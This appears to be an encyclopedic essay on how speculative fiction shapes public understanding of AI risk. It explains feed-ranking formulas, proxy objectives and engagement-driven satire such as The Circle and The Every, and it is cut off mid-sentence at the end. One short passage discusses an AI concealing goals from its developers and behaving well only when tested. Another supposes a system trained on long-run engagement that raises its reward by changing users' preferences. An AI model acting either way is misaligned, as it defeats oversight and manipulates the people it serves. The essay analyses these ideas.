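# Speculative fiction and public understanding of AI risk

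## Background: engagement optimisation, hidden goals and fiction

Speculative fiction is set in a world that differs from ours technically or socially. It includes science fiction, dystopias and near-future satire, and thinking machines are among its older subjects. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", is about artificial workers who rebel and destroy their masters. AI risk is harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It ranges from damage done by products already on the market to existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

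Fiction is relevant to AI risk because few people know much about how AI works. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* came out of four workshops that the Society, Britain's academy of sciences, held with a Cambridge research centre in 2017 and 2018. The Society reported that public expectations of AI usually come from people's own use of existing products and from prevalent stories about the future. Whether speculative fiction changes what people believe about AI risk is a separate question from whether it describes the danger correctly, since a film could persuade millions of people of something false.

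The Royal Society argued that false fears about AI matter because they can draw debate towards humanoid robots and away from bias, privacy and fragile digital infrastructure, and can push governments into regulating the wrong things. But it also reported that some participants who knew the history of nuclear power thought public fear had helped that industry build safety into its culture. These are the informed opinions of more than 150 specialists. It takes experiments and surveys to find out whether stories really have such effects.

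Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale threats. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalled that when the institute first talked about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She added that actual AI systems have "no malevolence, no human intent to them whatsoever". If she is right, a story about a machine that hates people gets the cause of the harm wrong, even where the harm is real. Social media feeds are a good example of how harm can arise without malice, because their basic arithmetic is public and simple.

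### The attention economy

The attention economy is a market in which companies earn money by capturing people's time and selling access to it. Most social media companies charge users little or nothing, and advertisers pay to reach them, so each extra minute a user spends in the app is worth something. Because people's time is limited, apps compete with each other and with television, books and sleep. Companies judge their success by engagement, meaning behaviour they can measure from moment to moment, such as clicks, replies and time spent. Engagement optimisation means choosing what to show people so as to raise those measures. News and fiction compete in the same market. The Royal Society noted that media outlets short of advertising income tend to fall back on familiar, alarming images (in Britain, the Terminator for stories about AI safety), and that dystopias hold an audience more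 easily than worlds in which nothing goes wrong.

### How a recommender system ranks a feed

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will react to each item and orders a feed by those predictions. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains the process in plain language. A platform holds far too many posts to examine each one for each user, so a fast, rough step first cuts them down to a few hundred candidates, which then go through four more operations.

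For each candidate post, a model estimates the probability that a particular user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The estimate comes almost entirely from how similar users reacted to similar posts in the past. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of their reactions to more than half a million videos.

The system then multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that engineers at the company have chosen for that kind of reaction. It adds up the results to give each post one score. Finally it sorts the posts by score, highest first. In symbols,

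score = (w_like × P_like) + (w_reply × P_reply) + …

where *P* is the predicted probability of a reaction and *w* is its weight.

In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its version of this formula, as Narayanan reported in a second piece, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The company, now called X, still describes the final score in its "For You" feed as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions per post, among them the chance that the user will mute, block or report. The weights multiply these predicted probabilities, not the number of likes a post already has. Rare reactions need large weights to make much difference to the sum, which is one reason a reply has a bigger weight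 than a like.

In an example with invented numbers, a system gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 15, and has three posts to rank. After the session, researchers ask users to rate each post out of 5.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score | Users' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 4 |
| A calm explainer | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.12 + 0.075 = 0.195 | 5 |
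| An insult to a rival group | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 | 2 |

The insult ranks first, the photo second and the explainer last. Users' own ratings put them in the reverse order. The insult gets the fewest likes of the three, but it ranks first because angry people on either side reply to it.

This result depends mostly on the weight given to replies. If that weight were zero, the feed would match the users' ratings. The insult moves into first place once the weight passes about 1.1, and above 4 the whole order reverses. Negative weights can offset this. In the August 2026 code, according to JOPR, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report minus 234. Counting only likes and replies, the insult scores 0.33 and the photo 0.10. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the user will report the insult lowers its score to 0.096, just below the photo's. Whether the formula fills a feed with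 anger therefore depends on which reactions the company counts, how much weight it gives them, and what people do when they see the posts.

The system shows the user the insulting post first, although none of its components has the goal of making anyone angry. The model estimates probabilities in the same way whatever a post is about. An engineer may have given replies a high weight in the hope of encouraging conversation between friends. The system then ranks the posts by score.

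### Proxy objectives

The example went wrong because the system maximised a proxy objective, a measurable quantity used in place of what its designers or users want. Narayanan explains that companies use engagement as a proxy because a platform may care about revenue, or about contented users who come back, but nobody can tell how showing one post at one moment affects either. Engagement gives feedback on every post. It also tracks the larger goals fairly well, since people who engage tend to return and see more advertisements. Problems arise when increasing engagement does not serve those goals.

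Before 2012, YouTube optimised for clicks, and misleading and sexualised thumbnails spread because they drew clicks. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, which a misleading thumbnail does little to raise if the viewer leaves after a few seconds. This was an improvement, but watch time is also a proxy, since people sometimes finish videos they later wish they had skipped.

Researchers have measured gaps between what social media feeds show people and what those people want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found such a gap in the political posts that Twitter's ranking chose. A study of 715 X users, described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found one between users' feeds and their stated values. One mechanism is that people with more extreme views engage more, so their reactions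 have more influence on what others see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested this by experiment.

### Three meanings of "hidden goal"

Stories about AI often centre on a goal that the characters discover too late. The phrase "hidden goal" can describe three different situations, and a story may be accurate about one but misleading about another.

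A company may keep a goal secret. When Twitter released its code in 2023, outsiders learned that the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The company's page for subscribers had advertised priority for their replies but didn't mention the boost to their ordinary posts. Publishing code reduces this secrecy but doesn't end it. Narayanan pointed out that Twitter's code left out the weights, because the company changes them too often, and that the company could not release the trained models without exposing users' private data. X's release of August 2026 included the weights, but Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (2026) reported that the company still held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. X said that spammers would use the information. That may well be true, but outsiders can't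 check it. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, experts at Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, raised a similar doubt about the training data and final model behind the feed, which were also missing.

Software may also have a goal that nobody intended, if "goal" means only the result towards which it in fact steers. In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by a score for "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of showing people more from friends and family and less from brands and media. The formula gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like. By 2019 the company had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and content that provoked outrage was gaining reach. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this correction also backfired, since divisive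 posts reliably get comments, though he says that only further internal documents could settle it. All of this could happen without anyone at Facebook wanting outrage. The company also hid what it had learned about this unplanned effect, and the public knows these details because a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents.

Finally, a machine may conceal a goal from the people who built it. This requires much more of the machine, which would need an aim its developers did not share, a model of how they would respond if they knew, and behaviour that varied with the chance of discovery. A feed ranker of the kind described above needs none of this. It estimates how users will react to posts and has no representation of its engineers. Whether other AI systems could come to conceal goals is a serious question in AI safety, but a feed full of angry posts is not evidence that they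 do.

The three situations also require different kinds of investigation. Leaks, court orders and published code can reveal a company's secret. They may reveal little about an unintended goal, because nobody wrote it down, so investigators have to compare what the system does with what its designers meant it to do. Concealment by a machine is even harder to detect, because a system that behaves well whenever people test it will pass ordinary tests.

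### The next reaction and the long run

The ranker in the worked example predicts only what the user, as she is now, will do with the next post. A company could instead train a system to maximise engagement over months. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries out sequences of actions and adjusts towards those that bring a higher total reward. Because what a person sees today can alter what she wants tomorrow, such a system can increase its reward by changing what she wants.

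Suppose cookery videos hold a user's attention for 10 minutes a day. Conspiracy videos hold it for only 6 minutes on the first day, but each day of watching adds a minute, up to a limit of 20. A ranker that looks only one day ahead would show cookery every day, because 10 minutes is more than 6, and would collect 300 minutes in thirty days. A system that showed conspiracy videos all month would collect 195 minutes in the first fifteen days and 300 in the rest, for a total of 495. Training on the monthly total would therefore favour the conspiracy videos. The system would be instructed only to increase viewing time, but it would do so by changing the user.

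In practice, the two designs differ less sharply. A one-step ranker also changes people, because they react to what it shows, the model learns from their reactions, and the next feed reflects both. Narayanan attributes many of the familiar problems of social media to this loop, and objects to blaming either the users or the algorithm alone. Platforms also show people unfamiliar kinds of content to find out whether they like it, which may give them new interests. But a one-step ranker is not rewarded for the changes it causes in users. They are by-products, and may raise or lower later engagement.

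A longer horizon doesn't always work against the user. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but reduced it over a year, so in that case maximising long-run engagement meant sending fewer, which also suited the people they annoyed. Someone who regrets the hours spent on an app may eventually delete it, and that loss counts against a system trained on engagement over the next year but not against one trained on the next minute. The worry about long-run training therefore depends on whether it is easier to keep people by satisfying them or by changing them, and the answer probably differs between products. Companies have trouble finding out because a six-month test is too slow for most decisions and they make many other changes in the meantime, so they keep long tests for a few important choices.

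### What better understanding would be

Three abilities seem a fairer test of whether fiction improves public understanding of AI risk than how fearful or calm it makes people. Some fears are exaggerated, and calm can also be misplaced.

The first is knowing, at least roughly, how the harm comes about. Narayanan explains that advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus succeed because so few people click on any advertisement that a tiny fraction clicking out of morbid curiosity is enough, and the software takes no account of everyone who recoils. People easily assume malice where there is none, and readers who keep seeing these pictures may imagine a malicious advertiser. Mistakes about the mechanism lead to mistakes about the remedy. Someone who thinks algorithms themselves are the problem will ask for a chronological feed, which is itself a simple algorithm and favours accounts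 that already have a large reach. Understanding the worked example would lead them to ask about the reply weight instead.

A person can fully understand the mechanism and still misjudge its likelihood, treating the worst result as certain or impossible. For harms that already occur, researchers can compare people's estimates with measured rates. Human extinction has no measured rate, and experts disagree widely about its likelihood, so researchers cannot mark any single estimate as correct. They can still check whether a person tells probable harms from remote ones, and whether the person's estimate changes with evidence or with the vividness of the last film they saw. Inflated hopes are also errors. The Royal Society's example was the 1954 promise by the head of the American atomic agency that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter", which critics were still quoting decades later.

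It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for what a feed shows. Around 2021 Facebook trained a model to recognise posts that its users considered "bad for the world", and used it to move such posts down the feed. The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, and the company deployed a weaker version. Talk of what "the algorithm" does can hide the fact that people made that choice. Other cases are less clear. Narayanan thinks that engineers have very little control over the effects of their adjustments, which would shift much of the responsibility from those who tune the weights to those who chose engagement as the target.

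Fiction can improve one part of people's understanding of AI risk without improving the others. A satire about a greedy platform might teach its audience who profits from anger without explaining how the feed produces it. A story about a scheming computer might make people think harder about distant dangers but also lead them to look for a malicious mind inside the machine. A survey that asks only whether people worry about AI would record a rise in concern in both cases.

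## What AI fiction usually depicts

The Royal Society held workshops with Cambridge in 2017 and 2018 for the AI narratives project, which set out to find which stories about AI were circulating and what effect they might have. Participants included literary scholars, historians, AI researchers and journalists. Their conclusions cover the English-speaking West, mainly Britain, and the Royal Society presented them as a synthesis of discussions, not a systematic review.

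Participants complained that the best-known stories give machines human bodies, swing between paradise and catastrophe, and come from a narrow range of authors. The Royal Society traced the human bodies to several causes. People regard themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they tend to imagine any other intelligence in human form, as they have imagined gods and demons. Fictional machines often do human jobs (C-3PO in *Star Wars* is a translator and diplomat), and film and television need roles for actors. Bodies also bring stereotypes. The T-800, the killer robot of the *Terminator* films, is an exaggeratedly muscular man, and Ava in *Ex Machina* is a conventionally beautiful woman. The Royal Society (2017) pointed out in a post about the project that real AI includes distributed systems that help doctors detect breast cancer or emergency services respond to floods.

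Some well-known stories do have bodiless AI. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people depend on and worship a worldwide machine until it fails. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent Minds govern society. The Society called such stories a notable sub-genre but did not estimate its size.

An analysis presented at the workshops identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring motif in films about AI. It used the Open Subtitles Corpus, a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles. Subtitles contain only dialogue, though, and "recurring" could mean a fifth of the films or nearly all of them.

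### Four types of fictional machine

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, were more systematic. They recruited six critics and a writer from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan to choose 115 AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. Of these, 93 came from novels and only seven from films. The specialists looked for a range of periods and media, works with a social impact, and AIs that differed from one another. When several AIs were alike, they kept the original.

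Two experts then graded each AI on a five-step scale for traits such as friendliness to humans, ability to learn, connection to a network and human shape. An animal-shaped machine scored 0.25 for human shape, and one with a human-like neck or hand scored 0.75. The graders agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The researchers used cluster analysis to sort AIs with similar grades into four groups, which they named.

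| Type | Number of AIs | Average friendliness (0 to 1) | Example | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.84 | Astro Boy | Housework |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.56 | HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* | Military |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.82 | Skynet, the network in *The Terminator* | Managing facilities |
| Machine | 18 | 0.58 | KEIGI-1 in *Inter Ice Age 4* | Single tasks, from babysitting to weapons |

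Human-type AIs are the largest group, at 40% of the sample, and writers have produced them since the genre began. HAL and Skynet, two of the most famous hostile machines in fiction, fall outside this group. The infrastructure type is the newest, with its earliest example dating from 1970. It accounts for 11 of the 29 works that the paper's table lists after 1995, compared with 7 for the human type. These numbers are small, and the paper elsewhere gives a total of 37 works for the same period, so the evidence for a shift is only suggestive.

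Almost all the AIs have some physical presence. Three of the groups averaged 0.93 or more on that trait, and infrastructure averaged 0.61. In the statistical analysis, a human shape was associated with greater intelligence, but a physical body in itself was associated with less. Network connection, learning and general ability were associated with more intelligence and less "humanity", the researchers' term for familiarity to human society. AIs that act as a crowd also seemed less human, and Osawa and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine an intelligence made up of many simpler ones. A recommender system has no body and runs on a network, so it is awkward to use as a character.

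These are correlations, and the two axes of intelligence and humanity together capture only 43.3% of the variation between the AIs. The specialists also kept only originals, which limits what the 40% can mean. If a hundred stories had copied the robots of *R.U.R.*, they would have kept only *R.U.R.* Their sample therefore describes the variety of AIs that writers have invented, but can't show how often a reader or viewer meets each kind.

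### Hopes, fears and plots

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs.

| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
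| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Each hope can become its paired fear if people lose control. An army of robots, for example, gives dominance to whoever commands it but may rise up once nobody does. The third pair is the closest to the attention economy, since an app that always supplied something absorbing could leave its users with less need for each other's company. Uprising is one of four fears, but the categories can differ in size, so it doesn't necessarily account for a quarter of the fearful stories.

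Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, studied only films. They searched the Internet Movie Database with keywords related to robots and artificial intelligence, arrived at 113 films, and collected 565 pages of plot synopses. Text-analysis software sorted the synopses into six classes, which the researchers called support, antagonist, relationship, production, rule and institution. From these they derived four representations of AI, based on whether it is portrayed as an individual or a system and as for or against humanity.

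Half of this scheme covers hostile AI, and half of that part concerns systems rather than individual robots. The scheme is useful because it includes more than one kind of dangerous AI in film. But "system against humanity" could cover both a computer that rules by decree and a platform that sells advertising, which cause harm in quite different ways. A plot synopsis may not explain the difference, because it records what happens to the characters and often leaves out how the machine works.

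### Differences between countries

The Royal Society's participants thought that Japanese fiction, like Western fiction, usually gives AI a body, but more often shows it as a friend or tool and less often as a slave or servant. The usual picture of an intelligent machine is the T-800 from the Terminator films in Britain and Doraemon, a blue robot cat, in Japan. Some of this difference may come from the audience rather than the country, since Doraemon is a children's character and the Terminator films are violent and made for adults.

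Osawa and colleagues' sample could help here, because it includes 55 Japanese works and 52 American ones. They treat this mix mainly as a weakness, since it leaves out most of the world and their results may reflect a Japanese outlook. The mix may also help explain why so many of their AIs scored as friendly. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* reported a similarly wide range in films, animation, literature and games, from AI as a tool to AI as a supporter, a companion and occasionally an equal partner. It also doesn't give the frequency of each relationship.

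Cambridge researchers extended the original work in a project called Global AI Narratives, and Cave and Dihal edited *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of essays on how different cultures picture intelligent machines. However, some countries' stories reach more foreign audiences than others. Peiro and colleagues cite industry figures that put the American share of the film market at 92.5% in the United States and 69% in Europe, whereas Chinese and Indian films sell far more tickets but mostly at home. European filmgoers may therefore know Hollywood's robots better than those of any European country.

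### Feeds and advertising systems in the samples

None of these classifications has a category for feeds, recommender systems or advertising. Osawa and colleagues describe one early example, Shinichi Hoshi's "Voice Net" (1970), in which an AI made up of telephone networks runs something like a recommendation system. They also discuss Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless*, whose AI monitors and predicts human activity and influences people through a humanoid robot. But the most common job of the infrastructure AIs in their sample is running facilities, and humanoid robots outnumber recommender systems.

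Researchers' search methods may explain part of that gap. A keyword search for robots and AI will tend to miss a film about a social media company if nobody has labelled the company's software as AI. In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), a critical survey of about ten years of short stories, Walton found a similar omission in the fiction itself. Most current AI uses machine learning, in which software adjusts itself to patterns in data, but Walton argues that stories about "AI" mostly ignore it and return to last century's questions: whether a machine can feel, whether a human can love one, and whether our creations will rise up against us.

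Other stories deal with gig work, social media and surveillance, and usually call the technology "the algorithm" or "the platform". Walton names fourteen recent examples, plus the television series *Black Mirror*. In most of them, automated management is cruel or deadening. Walton also cites several Chinese writers as exceptions to fiction's neglect of machine learning, including Chen Qiufan, whose stories in *AI 2041* (2021) cover deepfakes, smart insurance and technological unemployment.

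Labels can also skew a count in the other direction. A search for "machine learning" would find Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning" (2018), but the story is about robots who build a space elevator and move towards revolt, and Walton found almost nothing in it about how machine learning works. Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL" (2023) is about a language model, but one that stores the complete text of everything it was given. Real language models generally don't store their training texts exactly. Many people already believe that they do, and the story may reinforce that mistake. A coder who recorded only that the story is about a language model would miss the error.

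Unlike the studies that count stories, Walton's survey gives no total from which to calculate how rare the platform stories are. It also relies on one critic's choice and reading of the stories, and that critic had an argument to make about the harm that AI companies do. But the survey shows that a number of platform stories exist, so their near-absence from the other studies is partly due to how researchers define AI.

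### Are AI stories mostly about uprisings?

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) found that the choices of fictional robots and AIs matched what people would want a machine to do only 21.2% of the time. To find ethical test questions for robots, they asked a large language model to list science fiction in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. The list had 824 entries, including 95 nonfiction books. For each entry, the model recalled the key moments, described what the machine did and generated alternative actions. People then judged which actions they would want a machine to take.

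This is weak evidence that four in five fictional AIs are dangerous. The prompt asked for works with ethical decisions in them, so stories without them were less likely to be listed. People labelled answers to only 51 of the 9,056 questions, and a machine can make a choice that people dislike without rebelling against anyone. The model also worked from memory and made mistakes. According to Sermanet and colleagues, it explained Skynet's nuclear strike as a logical step to preserve the planet, but in the film Skynet attacks because it sees humans as a threat to itself. They reasonably considered such errors harmless for a set of test questions, but the errors would mislead anyone who wanted to know why fictional machines turn on people.

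By contrast, the 115 AIs that Osawa and colleagues graded have an average friendliness of about 0.73 on a scale that runs to 1, weighted by the size of each group. That average has its own bias, because the specialists left out imitations, and writers may have imitated the robot uprising more than any other plot.

Neither number is the share of AI stories that contain an uprising. The evidence supports the claim that loss of control is a common theme in films about AI and that uprising is one of its main forms, but not that most AI fiction is about uprisings. In the most carefully graded sample, the average AI falls towards the friendly end of the scale.

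The claim is more accurate for the best-known stories. The Royal Society's explanation was partly financial. Films are expensive, and studios prefer projects that resemble past successes, so the *Terminator* series, which began in 1984, was about to reach its sixth film when the Society published its report. A single film in such a series can reach more people than every platform story on Walton's list, although a count of works would weight them all equally.

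But even a famous story doesn't influence everyone in the same way. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) examined 121 mentions of fictional robots in computing papers and found that most were neutral or utopian.

Researchers who count uprisings also assume that these stories are about machines. Grba argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that AI in science fiction is usually a metaphor, which can illuminate the human condition but shouldn't be used to forecast technology. Osawa and colleagues similarly read many human-type robots as stand-ins for other people, and connect the workers of *R.U.R.* with slavery and racial discrimination. A researcher coding by theme would record the play as a machine uprising whether its audience came away worried about robots or about the treatment of labourers.

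## Stories about companies that compete for attention

Counts of fictional AIs mostly leave out stories about platforms, so close reading is the best way to learn how these stories explain platforms. The questions to ask of each work are what the company measures, who chose the measure, who profits, how people change their behaviour, and whether anyone can leave. The answers show how an author explains the platform, but not whether readers accept that explanation.

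Only some of the works below are about feeds in the strict sense. In the others, companies seek attention as a way to get purchases, personal data or good behaviour.

### Customers with the wrong profile

M. T. Anderson wrote the novel *Feed* (2002) before Facebook existed. Most of his characters, American teenagers of the future, have a computer link in their brains called the feed, which delivers chat, entertainment and advertisements. Companies keep a profile of what each person looks at and buys, and use it to decide what to offer next. The narrator, Titus, enjoys this, since the feed often seems to offer him what he wants before he knows he wants it.

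Violet, whom he meets on a trip to the Moon, got her implant later than most children do. She distrusts it, and after a hacker attacks the group's feeds, she goes round a shopping mall showing interest in things she doesn't want, hoping to build a profile so inconsistent that nobody can sell her anything. She succeeds, but her damaged implant begins to fail, and she gradually loses control of her body. Her family can't afford the repair, so she asks FeedTech, the company behind the feed, to cover it. FeedTech and its investors refuse because they can't reliably predict from her purchases what she will buy. By the end of the novel she is dying.

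Nobody at FeedTech wishes Violet harm, but the company cares about expected sales, and a customer it can't predict has a low expected value. In ordinary advertising, a muddled profile would bring the customer little more than some irrelevant advertisements. It is deadly for Violet because the company that profiles her also maintains a device she can't live without. The danger in Anderson's story therefore comes more from dependence than from persuasion, and people were dependent on the feed long before Violet fell ill. Her father refused to get one until a job interview went badly because he didn't have it. Titus is the kind of customer the system suits, and after seeing Violet near death, he spends the night ordering pair after pair of the same trousers.

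In *QualityLand* (2017), a satire by the German writer Marc-Uwe Kling, a retailer trusts a detailed but wrong profile of a customer. Everyone in the fictional country of QualityLand has a level between 1 and 100, which affects the jobs, loans and partners available to them. Peter Jobless (people take their surnames from a parent's occupation) scraps faulty robots for a living, and his low level puts him among those whom others call useless. His girlfriend leaves him when her own level rises and a matching service finds her a better partner. TheShop, the dominant online retailer, sends customers goods before they order them, and it sends Peter a pink dolphin-shaped vibrator. He doesn't want it, but TheShop refuses to take it back because it insists that its system is right about what he wants.

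Peter concludes that his whole profile must be wrong, and a wrong profile can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. If a shop shows a customer ten items and picks nine of them to suit a mistaken idea of his tastes, even random choices will agree with the mistake about nine times in ten, and the shop will count them as evidence. Levels can trap people in a similar way, since a person with a low level gets worse offers and so has fewer chances to rise. Unlike Violet, who spoiled her profile on purpose, Peter did nothing to cause the error in his, but he can't get it corrected because the company trusts its prediction more than his objection.

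### Participation scores in *The Circle*

Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle* (2013) applies the same kind of measurement to a company's staff. Mae Holland joins a Californian firm that has taken over most of the internet's search, social media and payment services. She answers customers' questions, and each customer rates her out of 100. If a rating is below 100, she writes back to ask why. Her managers then tell her that posting, commenting and going to company events matter too. Software uses this activity to give every employee a Participation Rank, or PartiRank. Mae's is poor, so she stays at her desk into the night, posting and commenting until she reaches the top 2,000. Later she gets targets for the purchases her recommendations lead to.

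A rank puts more pressure on people than an ordinary score. The Circle has more than 10,000 employees, and if all of them doubled their posting, the average rank would stay the same and at least 8,000 people would still be outside the top 2,000. Most of the staff therefore always have a reason to work harder, and the company gets the extra activity. Mae's managers never have to order her to stay late, because their talk of community makes her ashamed of having neglected it.

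Mercer, Mae's former boyfriend, moves away to escape her followers, but she demonstrates a new search tool by asking a live audience to find him. Strangers and drones pursue his truck until he drives off a bridge. One of the founders, appalled at what the company has become, asks Mae to help him stop it, and she betrays him. Eggers blames the other founders, who believe that secrecy is a kind of theft, but he also blames Mae, who comes to share that belief even though she knows how it led to Mercer's death.

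### Sabotage in *The Every*

In the sequel, *The Every* (2021), the Circle has bought an online retailer that resembles Amazon and renamed itself, and Mae is chief executive. Delaney Wells, a former forest ranger, joins the company to destroy it from within. The literary scholar Carmen Laguarta-Bueno points out that Delaney's rotation through the departments lets Eggers show readers a long series of products (*Surveillance Capitalism and the Normalization of Digital Surveillance*). The philosopher Evan Selinger discusses several more in *A Tech Critic Embraces Dave Eggers's "The Every"* (2021). The table lists six of the products the two critics describe.

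| Product | What it measures | What people do as a result |
|---|---|---|
| OwnSelf | Progress through the day's tasks, including minutes of laughter | Follow instructions until some can't make simple choices |
| TruVoice | Vocabulary and offensive language | Choose words that earn points |
| Samaritan | Other people's misconduct, filmed and totalled into a "Shame Aggregate" | Police strangers for things like queue-jumping |
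| Friendy | Expression, intonation and vital signs during conversations | Check whether their friends are sincere |
| HereMe | Speech in the home, for signs of abuse | Talk, laugh and even have sex more quietly |
| FaceIt | How symmetrical a face is | Stop trusting their own idea of beauty |

The characters learn to exploit these proxy objectives. Nicholas Russell, reviewing the novel for Gawker, noticed that the vocabulary score rises whenever a person uses a new word, even if it makes no sense in the sentence. In a department that scans people's treasured possessions and burns the originals, motion sensors track how fast employees work. The employees agree to go slowly, because one fast worker would raise the standard for everyone. The company's analysts also make errors. They infer from e-book data that many readers give up on *Jane Eyre* at around page 177, and one employee concludes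 that Charlotte Brontë should have written less about the frightening Grace Poole and more about the romance.

Delaney plans to propose products so bad that the public will turn against the company. She and her flatmate Wes, a programmer, keep coming up with ideas, and the Every accepts them. She invents an app called Friendy, which she expects to provoke rage. It exposes a billion lies and causes widespread misery, but it becomes the most downloaded app in a decade in Japan and South Korea, and people soon treat it as a measuring instrument, like a thermometer. Delaney complains, "Nothing goes too far. Nothing breaks."

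The plan fails because of the order the products arrive in. Selinger describes people accepting an app that tells them whether they enjoyed a meal, then one that tells them whether they are happy, and later one that finds their passion. By then they have lost confidence in their own judgement, and an app called Consensus lets a crowd decide whether they should eat lunch or have children. Each idea that would have appalled people at first is only one step beyond what they already use, so Delaney's worst proposals never look outrageous enough.

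HereMe succeeds because it is supposed to prevent domestic violence, so anyone who objects seems to be defending the violence. According to Laguarta-Bueno, Eggers has said in interviews that people will adopt almost anything that makes them feel safer. He gives his characters very little chance to refuse. Delaney finds a report on a long-term user of OwnSelf who was stranded at the bottom of a stairwell because her app had not updated. When researchers offered to let her leave the trial, she couldn't decide. Wes joins the Every hoping to improve it, as does Delaney's old professor, and Delaney starts to think that a company with control over every product on sale could stop global warming.

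### Surveillance capitalism and "favorably disposed normalization"

Laguarta-Bueno reads the novel through *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) by Shoshana Zuboff, a former Harvard business professor. Zuboff argues that companies such as Google take records of human behaviour as free raw material, turn them into predictions of what people will do, and sell the predictions. The most reliable way to make a prediction come true is to influence the person it concerns, so the companies move from watching people to steering them. In the attention economy, by contrast, companies sell people's time. OwnSelf is a good example of the business Zuboff describes, since it tells its users what to do all day and is popular with advertisers.

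Eggers's *The Circle* appeared six years before Zuboff's book, and the surveillance scholar Peter Marks, whom Laguarta-Bueno cites, credits the novel with anticipating her main ideas. Their agreement is still weak evidence that either is right about the industry, because both could be mistaken in the same way.

The second theory in Laguarta-Bueno's article comes from Selinger and Judy Rhee, who distinguish between two reactions to constant monitoring. In "unexceptional habituation", people have been watched so often that it no longer moves them. In "favorably disposed normalization", they go further and come to see surveillance as acceptable or even desirable. Eggers dramatises the second when Delaney visits a noodle restaurant where a sign warns customers that there are no cameras and that they eat there at their own risk. People who were only used to cameras wouldn't notice their absence.

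Selinger, whose own theory the novel illustrates, reviewed it warmly. His papers, which he calls dry, explain normalisation with concepts from law, psychology and philosophy. Eggers can take a character through the process one step at a time, as in the scene where Delaney learns that FaceIt scored her higher than Wes's girlfriend. She is pleased, then ashamed of believing that a machine could judge beauty, then pleased again.

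He also thought it disingenuous of Eggers to imagine that hardly anyone would object to software rewriting old books, given how bitterly Americans argue about statues and school history lessons. He called it "unduly patronizing" to assume that people would never tire of formulaic stories, and he mentioned smart glasses as a technology the public had once rejected. A novelist decides how the public in a novel reacts, so Friendy's success can make normalisation easier to understand but can't show how often it happens.

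Other reviewers were harsher. Laguarta-Bueno reports that Sara Collins, in the Guardian, found the book lacking in the kind of humanity that readers would remember after finishing it, while Ron Charles of the Washington Post called the 577-page book "a 27-hour TED Talk" and wanted something more radical. Some critics had been just as harsh about *The Circle*. Russell quotes a Wired review that accused Eggers of using straw men to prove his points, and notes that Kirkus called the book "scolding". Russell also finds the sequel simplistic and self-satisfied, but defends it by arguing that the technology industry is itself so crude and obvious that a subtle treatment would fail to capture it.

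The dispute over crudeness affects what readers might learn. If the public in *The Every* is foolish enough to welcome anything, the company hardly needs to hide what it does, and readers may conclude that customers are the problem. Laguarta-Bueno argues that Eggers deliberately makes it hard to identify with anyone and offers no escape, so that readers feel an unease that "may at best lead them to take action". Her examples of action are refusing certain apps, keeping smart speakers out of the house and sharing less data. These are individual choices, whereas Selinger lists collective action and breaking up monopolies among the possibilities Eggers left unexplored. Laguarta-Bueno relied on the text and its reviews, and did not ask readers what they did after finishing the book.

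### A model that writes divisive statements

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published the short story "Sort by Controversial" in 2018. Its narrator works at a small company that trains a neural network on Reddit, a discussion site whose users vote posts up or down. The company also trains the network to predict how controversial a post will be, a measure Reddit can use to sort posts. The narrator explains that "Controversy sells" (Alexander, 2021, an authorised audio version).

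Reddit's own formula for controversy, which the site made public with its code, makes the idea more concrete:

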